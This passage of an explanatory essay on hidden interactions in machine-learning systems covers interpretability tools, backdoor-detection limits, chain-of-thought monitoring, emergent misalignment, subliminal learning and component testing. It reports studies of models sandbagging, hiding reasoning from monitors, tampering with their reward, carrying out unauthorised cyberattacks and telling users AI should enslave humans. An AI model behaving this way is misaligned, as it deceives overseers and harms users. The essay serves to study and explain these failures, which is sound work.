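where the first term measures the error in rebuilding h, the second makes it costly to use many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. What comes out is a dictionary of directions. People, or another model, then label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Given the two-unit layer above, and inputs that mostly contain one feature each, an autoencoder could recover all three directions.

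Combinations are harder. The values for A and B together, (0.5, 0.87), form a separate direction, also with length 1. The autoencoder can represent that point as A plus B, with a penalty of 2λ, or as a single new feature, with a penalty of λ. If the pair is common, training may add a fourth dictionary entry that lists the combination as if it were a single feature. If the pair is rare, it has little effect on the loss, so the dictionary may represent it badly. Elhage and colleagues point out that one set of values can have several possible explanations when more features are present than the arrangement allows for. When A, B and C all occur, the stored values are the same as for an empty input, so no method that reads only this layer can distinguish the two cases.

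Researchers judge an autoencoder by how closely it rebuilds the recorded values and by how well the original network still works when the rebuilt values replace the real ones. Both measures are averages over many inputs, so a good score can hide a rare failure, as with SPEX.

### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists features but not how one leads to another. An attribution graph shows those connections for a single answer, and researchers usually build it from transcoders. A sparse autoencoder uses sparse features to reconstruct the values at one place in the network. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that it imitates what a block of the network does to its input.

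The procedure starts with one prompt. Researchers replace certain blocks of the network with their transcoders and add back whatever the transcoders got wrong, as an error term. The result behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, because the error terms belong to it. Next they freeze the attention patterns, which determine the positions in the text that each word draws on, along with some scaling factors. Every remaining connection is then linear, and the influence of one feature s on another feature t is a simple product,

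A(s→t) = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

The nodes of the graph are the words of the prompt, the features active on it, and the output. The graph can have very many nodes, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps only the 7,500 most influential features. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, which studies a Google model with 4 billion parameters, human experts work out the final circuit from the graph.

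*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on 100 prompts, using two measures of how much such graphs explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs only through features and never through an error term, which stands for what the graph can't explain. Completeness is more lenient, since it gives partial credit to a node when features account for much of its input. The best design scored 0.617 on replacement and 0.902 on completeness, so nearly two-fifths of the influence passed through error terms on the stricter measure. Another design came second on replacement even though it was the worst at reproducing the network's values. It had more features active at once, which gave influence more routes through the graph, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more accurate description.

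For hidden interactions, the choice of nodes matters more than the score. The unit described earlier outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so it is inactive on a prompt that supplies just one of them, and a feature that depended on it would be missing from the graph. A backup that starts only after another part fails would also be missing. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph uses them but doesn't explain how they arose. An attribution graph can help an engineer understand a failure that has already happened, but it provides little information about a combination that nobody has tried.

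### Looking for a flaw that somebody planted

Inspectors of ordinary networks rarely know whether they have missed something. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model, and another team, or a set of methods, tries to find it. The planted flaw serves as a test oracle for the inspection, because the organisers know what is there and can count hits, misses and false alarms. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. But such counts apply only to flaws like the planted one. Someone looking for sandbagging knows what sort of behaviour to expect, while nobody knows what sort of behaviour a hidden interaction will produce.

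Inspectors are also starting to work inside companies. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training runs, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

In some cases, inspection provably fails. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two main results about backdoors, which are concealed behaviours that appear only on inputs carrying a secret trigger. Each result holds only under specific conditions.

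The black-box result covers any machine-learning model, provided the inspector can only submit inputs and read outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography assumes, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the secret key.

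In the white-box result, an inspector with full access, including the architecture, weights and training data, still cannot efficiently distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. The result covers only models that learn over random features, where the inner weights are fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the final layer. For one such type, random Fourier features, the proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. For simple networks with one layer of random units, it assumes that sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard. The result holds even if the attacker must use the prescribed data and training procedure and controls only the random numbers.

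Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. For an inspector who holds the weights, however, their proof covers only networks whose inner layers stay fixed during training, and most networks in use adjust those layers. Attackers can also plant backdoors by tampering with the training data, which *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes from cryptographic backdoors. An accidental interaction may well be easier to find than a backdoor because nobody is trying to conceal it. Still, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient inspection method can be guaranteed to work on every network, although engineers may be able to prove limited properties of a particular one.

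### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. They use this text, called the chain of thought, to work through long calculations step by step, and people can read it without first decoding the network's internal workings. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading it can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations, recommended investing in the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

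The reasoning a model writes out may omit what caused its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. These results may overstate the problem. Exame also cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

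A monitor can also do worse with more text. In a security simulation that Exame reports, one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of them when it had only the actions and 51 per cent when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI did not give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. AISI points out that models from the same family may share blind spots, which would itself be an interaction between the monitor's failures and the agent's.

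In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues asked which stages of development make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. They tracked two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without writing anything down, which leaves nothing to read, and how well it can change what it writes when told to, which is called controllability. Better text prediction in the first stage of training and some changes of architecture improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text produced by other models could both raise controllability. Wang and colleagues call the measures imperfect, but they expect models' written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a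 post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence linking better prediction to unwritten reasoning.

Recent models fit that expectation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. OpenAI's own figures, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, show that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases when that reasoning ran to roughly a thousand tokens, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks contained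 no written reasoning. Most of these tests measure what a model can do when asked, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out of their written reasoning in ordinary use. AISI also found that models still struggle to keep a topic out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words.

Developers may be able to slow or reverse the decline in how informative models' reasoning is. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studied models whose reasoning had become less informative, in some cases because training had pressured them to satisfy a monitor. Further training restored much of what had been lost. The same method also helped monitors predict the safety-related behaviour of undamaged models on three benchmarks.

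A model's written reasoning is most useful for finding hidden interactions that appear in the text, as when an agent notes two instructions and combines them badly. It is unlikely to help with the vision model that changed its answer from "Black" to "Brown" after a slight blur and a few wrong letters, because that change may arise among the network's units before the model writes anything.

### Copying, rerunning and altering a network

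Engineers can replay even a failure of that kind, which accident investigators usually cannot do. Perrow had to work from testimony and printouts because nobody could run Three Mile Island again with the closed valve open. Engineers can copy a network, repeat the computation with the same input and random choices, and then change one thing at a time. With the vision model, they could run the clean and the damaged question side by side and copy unit values from the clean run into the damaged one, layer by layer, until the answer changed back to "Black". That would show where the two disturbances met, even if nobody could say what each unit there meant.

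This partly answers UNIDIR's doubt about reading and altering code. Altering a network is easy, and an engineer can measure the effect of each change on as many inputs as time allows. A few copies of the network running in parallel can easily handle the few thousand random tests that would probably catch the ten-way failure. Copies don't help with a combination too rare for random tests to reach, unless someone already has an input that triggers it.

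Replaying a failure also requires a record of the network's inputs, which a copy of the weights doesn't contain. If a submersible sinks with its memory, its engineers still have the network, but not the inputs that made it fail. Those inputs depended on conditions such as the state of the sea, wear on a sensor and other machines nearby.

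## How training data links behaviours that nobody meant to link

Training puts some hidden interactions into a network's weights before anyone uses the network, so they do not depend on the state of the sea or a worn sensor.

Modules let a programmer rewrite a program's date display without affecting its fuel pumps, but training offers no such guarantee. When a training step adjusts the parameters to improve the answer to one example, A, the output for a different input, B, changes by about

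−η ∇L_A · ∇f_B,

where η is the step size, ∇L_A the slope of the loss on A, and ∇f_B the slope of the output for B. The dot means multiplying the two slopes for each parameter and adding up the products. If A and B relied on separate parameters, as two modules do, the sum would be zero. In a network that uses the same parameters for everything, it rarely is. Developers depend on this, since it lets a network trained on some photographs of dogs recognise dogs it has never seen. Unwanted changes spread in the same way.

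Suppose a unit scores pictures for boats by computing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the picture contains a boat shape and x₂ is 1 if it contains water. Both weights start at 0, and every training picture shows a boat on water and has a target score of 1. Each training step raises both weights equally until they reach 0.5. The unit then scores every training picture correctly, but it also gives a score of 0.5 to an empty lake, which appeared in no training picture.

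### Equal test scores, different networks

Weights of 1 and 0, or of 0 and 1, would fit those pictures just as well. More pictures of boats on water wouldn't help to choose between these solutions, but a picture of a boat on a trailer would score 1 with the first pair and 0 with the second. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

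They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on the same labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes chance choices such as the starting weights. The researchers then tested them on ordinary photographs, on heavily degraded versions, and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings:

| Test | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
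|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The seed made almost no difference to scores on ordinary photographs, but its effect was more than twenty times as large on pixelated ones. This is an interaction between the seed and the condition of the picture. A copy's score on ordinary photographs also did little to predict its score on damaged ones. Even on ordinary photographs, two copies gave different answers about 16 per cent of the time, so they made different mistakes despite their nearly equal scores.

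Larger training sets did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a network first trained on 300 million images. Accuracy on ordinary images rose to 86.2 per cent, but the copies' accuracy on images with changed contrast still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

In these experiments, the solution each copy reached depended on chance. Researchers have since found cases where training a language model produces the same unwanted solution run after run.

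### A narrow lesson that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, were studying how well language models can describe their own behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, which means they trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a programming request, such as one for a function that copies a file, with code that contained a security flaw but was not labelled as insecure. When the team asked the retrained model to rate its own alignment with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100, and they began asking it about other subjects.

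The model learned the narrow task, writing insecure code in more than 80 per cent of cases, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish report on the *Nature* version of the study. But it also told users that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a bored person take expired medicines. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, against almost none from the original GPT-4o, and the rate was 5.9 per cent on 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

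The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the controls. A model trained on the same requests with secure answers showed no misalignment, and neither did one trained on the insecure answers when users had asked for flawed code for teaching purposes. The effect therefore required both flawed code and a request that gave no innocent reason for it. The insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often than jailbroken models, which had learned to comply with them, but it gave more malicious answers to innocent questions. A model trained on only 500 different examples of insecure code showed little misalignment.

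Insecure code turned out to be a fairly weak cause of misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice produced more misalignment than insecure code did, while the matching sets of correct advice produced none. Advice with subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than advice with obvious ones, so the cause may be hard to find by reading the data. Later tests found the same effect in other models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27–35 per cent of prompts outside the training topic, after fine-tuning on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport.

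### Why the lesson spreads

To find an explanation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that grew stronger usually responds to morally questionable characters in ordinary text. When the researchers added this "toxic persona" direction to the original model, it gave misaligned answers, and when they subtracted it from the retrained models, misalignment fell. They suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its initial training. Strengthening a bad character lowers the loss during fine-tuning because it makes wrong advice more likely, but it also affects the model's answers on other subjects, such as politics and money.

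*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Nadaf tested the persona account on the open model Qwen2.5-14B. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model process identical text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded the pattern of differences in its internal values. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the recorded pattern to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. However, blocking the pattern also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad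 behaviour, so part of the reduction may have come from the model learning less. Nadaf also did not reproduce the result of the teaching control. Models trained on code for teaching gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent misaligned answers, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for models trained on ordinary insecure code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts a new character. They measured how close 822 questions were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and data, questions closer to the data tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When the team rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also tried to suppress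 misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model, but misalignment increased, which would not happen if the two models shared a single "evil" direction.

Nadaf disagrees with Li's team about what the link is, but both find it in the model before the narrow training begins. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites related evidence that a model learns the broad change more easily than a change confined to one task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in search of alternatives, but found no strong run whose model fitted the narrow data equally well and was clearly better behaved elsewhere. Training again may therefore not give a safer result, unlike trying another seed in the image experiment.

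The spread has limits. For *training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Anthropic trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that the company knew the model could cheat on. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its own reward. But Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* points out that the model still refused ordinary harmful requests unless the researchers told it that a grader would score the answer. The cheating spread from one graded task to others, so a tester who never mentioned grading could have missed it.

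### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In emergent misalignment, an inspector could see that the code was flawed, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect that leaves nothing visible in the data, which they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format, and train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before training. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that violent tendencies also passed between models through data that never mentioned violence.

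In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, teacher and student had to start from the same base model, and they offered a mathematical reason. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and the teacher's instructions or training have the effect of shifting its parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about J · Δ, where J is the slope of the output with respect to the parameters. A step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student by η(J · Δ)J. The part of that movement in the direction of Δ is proportional to

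η(J · Δ)²,

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on lists of numbers can therefore bring the student closer to the teacher in general, including on questions about cats. A student with different starting parameters has different slopes, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Later work found that this condition is a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small language models that exist in several versions, some differing only in their starting weights or the order of their training data. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students were more likely than any control to name the teacher's animal, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed,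 19 per cent still beat every control, far more than expected by chance, but their median gain was only 0.8 points.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, but Tang and colleagues did see it with full training. The effect can also depend on whether a conversation opens with the same standing instructions as in training. With suitable training settings, one of Nief and colleagues' student models named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with those instructions, but in only 12.9 per cent without them. The original model's rate was 8.9 per cent. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favourite colour could increase the student's liking for a related colour even more than for the same one, so a test for the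 teacher's exact trait may miss the effect.

Developers commonly train models on the outputs of other models, so these links can form without anyone intending them.

### Two sets of data acting together

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found interactions between whole sets of data. In one experiment, the first set came from a model told to answer in German but contained no German words, and the second was ordinary, harmless data of a similar kind. Student models trained on either set alone never answered in German. Those trained on both did so in up to 72 per cent of replies when a particular name appeared in the prompt, and never without the name. If an answer in German counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the interaction formula gives 0.72 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.72, so the whole effect comes from the combination. Clarke and colleagues saw a weaker version of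 the effect with broadly misaligned behaviour.

The boat-scoring unit shows how harmless data can have this effect. After training only on boats on water, both weights are 0.5, and a boat on a trailer scores 0.5. If training also includes pictures of an empty lake, with a target score of 0, the only weights that fit all the pictures are 1 for the boat and 0 for the water. The boat on the trailer then scores 1, twice its earlier score, even though the added pictures contain no boats. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the second set of data likewise teaches a model that the kind of task does not explain the unusual behaviour, which leaves the name as the explanation.

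The researchers ran their language experiments on two small open models, using data they had constructed. The finding means that whether extra harmless data strengthens or weakens an unwanted behaviour can depend on what else is in the training set. It does not mean that adding good data is generally dangerous, since in several earlier studies extra harmless data made no difference or weakened an unwanted behaviour.

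### What item-by-item checks miss, and what finds it

Filtering data one item at a time has the same weakness as unit testing. A reviewer could find the flaw in a piece of insecure code without having any reason to expect that training on it would lead to malicious answers about something else. In subliminal learning, a reviewer would pass every list of numbers. A reviewer would also pass the 208 obsolete bird names that Betley and colleagues used to make a model behave like a person from the nineteenth century. Clarke's result also undermines a check that takes more computation, training a model on each suspect set separately and testing what it learned. A developer with 50 sources of data would have 1,225 pairs to test, each requiring its own training run.

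It makes more sense to train on the full mixture and test the resulting model, provided the tests include prompts that imitate each part of the training set. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing in good data and adding a round of training on helpful and harmless answers. After any of the three, a model could look safe on standard questions but still misbehave in contexts that resembled the original bad data. Li's distance measure could help testers choose their prompts, since it identifies the most exposed questions before fine-tuning.

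Comparing the model's internal values before and after training can give an earlier warning. When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature rose clearly with only 5 per cent bad examples, while the models still scored zero on the misalignment tests. Misaligned answers appeared only in mixtures with 25 per cent bad health advice or 75 per cent insecure code. The feature was also among the 100 that had grown most on the fine-tuning data, so the researchers could have shortlisted it without knowing which questions would expose the problem. They acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and had retrained the model only briefly.

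Similar methods work on traits that leave no visible sign in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the change in a student model's weights to identify the trait it has acquired, without access to the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes other methods that pick out the suspect part of a data set or compare a model's average internal responses to two data sets. These methods can find what a filter misses because they examine the data or the model as a whole.

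Once someone has found emergent misalignment, it can take surprisingly little data to reduce it. Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent. Retraining on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, lowered the score to 0.5 per cent. Good behaviour evidently spreads through shared parameters too, although these scores come from standard questions and would not reveal misbehaviour that appears only in a particular context.

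Finding the problem in a commercial model is harder. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found, and that it could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for the misaligned behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

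## Interactions between components and between separate systems

Few commercial products consist of a single network. A driving system may use one model to estimate distances and another to find pedestrians, with a lot of ordinary code between them. Different teams often train and update these parts on their own schedules.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes several ways in which components can disrupt one another. It is mainly about the maintenance costs that a team puts off by building quickly, but the mechanisms it describes also produce hidden interactions.

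### How connected models interfere with one another

Sculley and colleagues sum up entanglement as "changing anything changes everything". Training sets how much a model relies on each input based on all the others, so a change to one input alters how much the model should rely on the rest. They imagine a company that replaces its product numbers but gives its model both the old and the new ones during the changeover. The model keeps using the old numbers for some products. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions for those products go wrong, although nobody has changed the model.

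A correction cascade begins when a team has a model for one problem and needs an answer to a slightly different one. Suppose a delivery company can predict journey times by van. It trains a small second model to adjust the van prediction for bicycles, and a third to adjust the bicycle prediction for snow. This saves work at first. But the second model has learned to compensate for the van model's errors as well as for the difference between vans and bicycles, so a more accurate van model can make the bicycle predictions worse. Eventually the company may be unable to improve any one model without damaging the system.

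Undeclared consumers are systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. If a fraud model writes its scores to a shared log, another team may start using them to decide which customers get discounts. When the fraud team later changes the scale of the scores, the discounts change too, and the fraud team's tests don't detect this.

In a feedback loop, a model's output eventually affects its own input. A shop's recommendation model learns from customers' clicks, but customers can click only on what it has shown them. A hidden feedback loop runs through more than one system. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page on which one model chooses products and another chooses reviews. If the first model improves, people click differently on the reviews, the second model learns from those clicks, and its new choices affect how people respond to the products. If engineers rarely update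 the models, the loop's effects build up slowly, and engineers may take a long time to notice it.

Conventional software has similar problems. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code left in its system behaved unexpectedly. But programmers have better tools for finding connections between pieces of code. A compiler can trace which parts of a program call which others, while tools for tracing where data comes from and who uses it were far less common when Sculley's team wrote.

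### How an improvement can make the whole worse

Sculley and colleagues warn that a model has probably adapted to any errors in its input, so silently correcting those errors can make the model perform worse. In an invented driving system, one model estimates the distance to the car ahead and always reads 4 metres short. A second model decides when to brake. The car should brake at a true distance of 40 metres, so the second model learns in training to brake when the estimate is 36, and the car brakes at the right moment.

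The distance team then removes the error. Its own test score improves from an average error of 4 metres to zero. But the braking model still waits for a reading of 36, which now comes at a true distance of 36 metres, and the car brakes 4 metres too late. The size of the braking error in each case is:

| | Braking model fitted to the old readings | Braking model fitted to correct readings |
|---|---|---|
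| Distance model reads 4 metres short | 0 metres | 4 metres (too early) |
| Distance model is correct | 4 metres (too late) | 0 metres |

The interaction formula gives 0 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −8, because each change does harm alone but the two together do none. If the distance team compared its readings with true distances and the braking team kept testing with stored readings from the old model, both teams' unit tests would pass and miss the problem.

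Retraining the braking model fixes the problem in this case. Sculley and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old signal until every system that uses it is ready for the new one, although somebody then has to maintain several versions.

Retraining does not always help, however. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a model better by its own test but makes a later model worse even after the later model has been retrained. They compare the later model with the best one that anybody could build from the original data, and divide the shortfall into three parts:

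excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

Upstream error comes from information that the earlier model has lost, which no later model can restore. For example, an image model might become better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same description, which would leave a later model that identifies breeds with less information about breed to use. Approximation error occurs when the information is present but the later model is too simple to use it. The later model might be able to separate two classes only with a straight line, for instance, when the improved outputs require a curve. Estimation error occurs when the later model could use the information but has too few examples to learn how. Improving the earlier model can increase any of these errors.

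When a model relies on two earlier models, improving one of them can also make the whole system worse. Suppose a braking model stops a car if either of two detectors reports a pedestrian. Out of 100 pedestrians, the first detector misses 20 and the second misses 10 others, so together they miss nobody. The first detector's developers then release a better version that misses only 10, but these are the same 10 that the second detector misses. Together, the detectors now miss 10 people. If both detectors give the same output for those people as for an empty road, retraining the braking model cannot enable it to detect them.

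Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of images.

### Why specifications matter when parts are joined

Programmers usually expect that fixing one module will improve the whole program, or at least not make it worse. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) explains this expectation with a program that computes taxes. One module calculates a person's income, another calculates the deductions, and a third writes the tax return. The law determines the right answer for each. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault lies in the income module. Correcting that module can expose an existing error elsewhere.

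In the driving example, the team knew only that the system worked, because the braking model had no such specification. A specification would have stated that the car must brake at 40 metres, and a tester who fed in correct distances would have found that the model braked at 36. The team would then have known about the compensating error before anyone corrected the distance readings.

Kästner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a real program that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists the objects it finds, a language model turns them into 500 possible sentences, and a ranking model picks one. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses at a keyboard, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption described a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer. Researchers then corrected the list by hand, removing the computer and marking every object actually in the picture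 as certain. The new caption was worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the correction put more weight on the glasses, and that the language model assigned a higher probability to a person wearing them.

It is also hard to decide which model to repair. In another picture, the program reported a blender on top of a cake. The detector had wrongly identified a blender, though with low confidence. The language model had produced an odd sentence, and the ranking model had chosen it although it was only 108th on the language model's list. None of the three models worked perfectly, and no specification determines which should have caught the mistake.

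Language models that carry out long tasks present the same difficulty, since one mistake often leads to others. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) mapped which kinds of error tend to follow which, and gave the map to models searching for errors in records of failed tasks. With the map, the score of one of these models, GPT-oss-120B, for identifying both the kind of error and where it occurred rose only from 4.6 to 9.5 out of 100. Its score on records of programming tasks stayed at zero.

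Kästner and colleagues point out that ordinary software falls short of the tax example too. In the 1990s, telephone companies found that call forwarding and call waiting could conflict over how to handle a call to a busy line. Two add-ons for a blogging program can each work as described and still garble a text when both edit it. A heater, a fan and an automatic window can affect one another through the air in a room, which none of their programs describes. Programmers therefore keep add-ons apart where possible and otherwise set simple rules for conflicts, such as having a car choose the lowest of several suggested speeds. When a dispute arises, programmers can usually work out a specification for ordinary software, but seldom for a learned component.

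### What the tests of two real products covered

*Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how well testers had covered the connections between components in Rasa, an open-source system that companies including Airbus and Adobe have used to build customer-service chatbots. Rasa has 29 components, 15 of which contain trained models. Some components split a customer's message into words, some work out what the customer wants, and others choose the reply. Developers pick components and settings in a configuration file, so different chatbots use different combinations.

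The researchers read the code and documentation to find every way two or more components, at least one of them learned, could affect each other. They found 43 general patterns, which produced 230 specific cases when they filled in the names of the components. Some were hard to find. For example, one component that extracts names and places depends on another that looks for fixed patterns of text, but the documentation does not mention this dependency.

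They then added code that recorded which components ran in each of Rasa's 461 tests. For this comparison, they reduced the 230 cases to 199 by leaving out those in which one component merely inherits code from another, and some combinations that developers can't use together.

| What the tests exercised | Share |
|---|---|
| Program statements | 93.2% |
| Branches in the code | 92.0% |
| Patterns of interaction | 18 of 37 |
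| Specific interactions | 30 of 199 |
| Checks on whether an output is reliable | 0 of 50 |
| Choices between several components' outputs | 0 of 18 |

The tests ran almost all of the code but covered only 15 per cent of the interactions. That figure overstates how much was tested, because an interaction counted as covered if its components ran in the same test, even if the test didn't check their joint effect. Many of the untested interactions may be harmless, because the researchers counted ways for components to affect each other, not faults. The most worrying gap is the untested reliability checks, which are supposed to detect when a learned component's answer can't be trusted and switch to a fallback.

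The main reason for the gap is that only 65 of the 461 tests ran a component together with those that feed it. Cao and colleagues inserted 1,447 artificial faults in the code, one at a time, to see how much such tests contribute. The full set of tests caught 76 per cent of the faults, but only about a fifth of those specific to machine learning, such as a change to how a network sets its starting weights. Of the tests that ran several components together, 45 per cent caught at least three-quarters of the faults in the code they ran, compared with 20 per cent of the tests of single components.

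The team also trained three standard configurations of Rasa with the faults that had escaped. Fewer than half of the 341 faults affected any of the three, and only 22 made the chatbot measurably worse. When the researchers used three-quarters of the training data, that number rose to 83. A fault's visibility can therefore depend on how it interacts with both the configuration and the data.

Rasa's tests reached 93 per cent coverage but missed most of the connections between components, and a newer product shows that faults can reach users in such a case. In *All Green, Still Broken*, Bilal and Mughal (2026) studied a rental-search assistant they had built. The assistant uses one language model to screen listings and another to draft messages to landlords. In six weeks its test suite grew to 1,553 cases, all of which had to pass before each release. The developers also made 252 bug fixes in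 that time, and at least six faults visible to users got through the tests.

Bilal and Mughal sorted the fixes by where each fault had arisen. They placed 110 of them, or 44 per cent, at four boundaries that tests of single components don't observe:

- 35 were in sequences of steps that a user carries out
- 29 were in the web browser
- 23 appeared only in the second of the two countries that the product served
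- 23 involved rules that apply to the whole system.

In one case the team deliberately increased the number of listings it collected, and a monitor set for the old number reported a breakdown. The monitor had passed all its tests because each test also used the old number.

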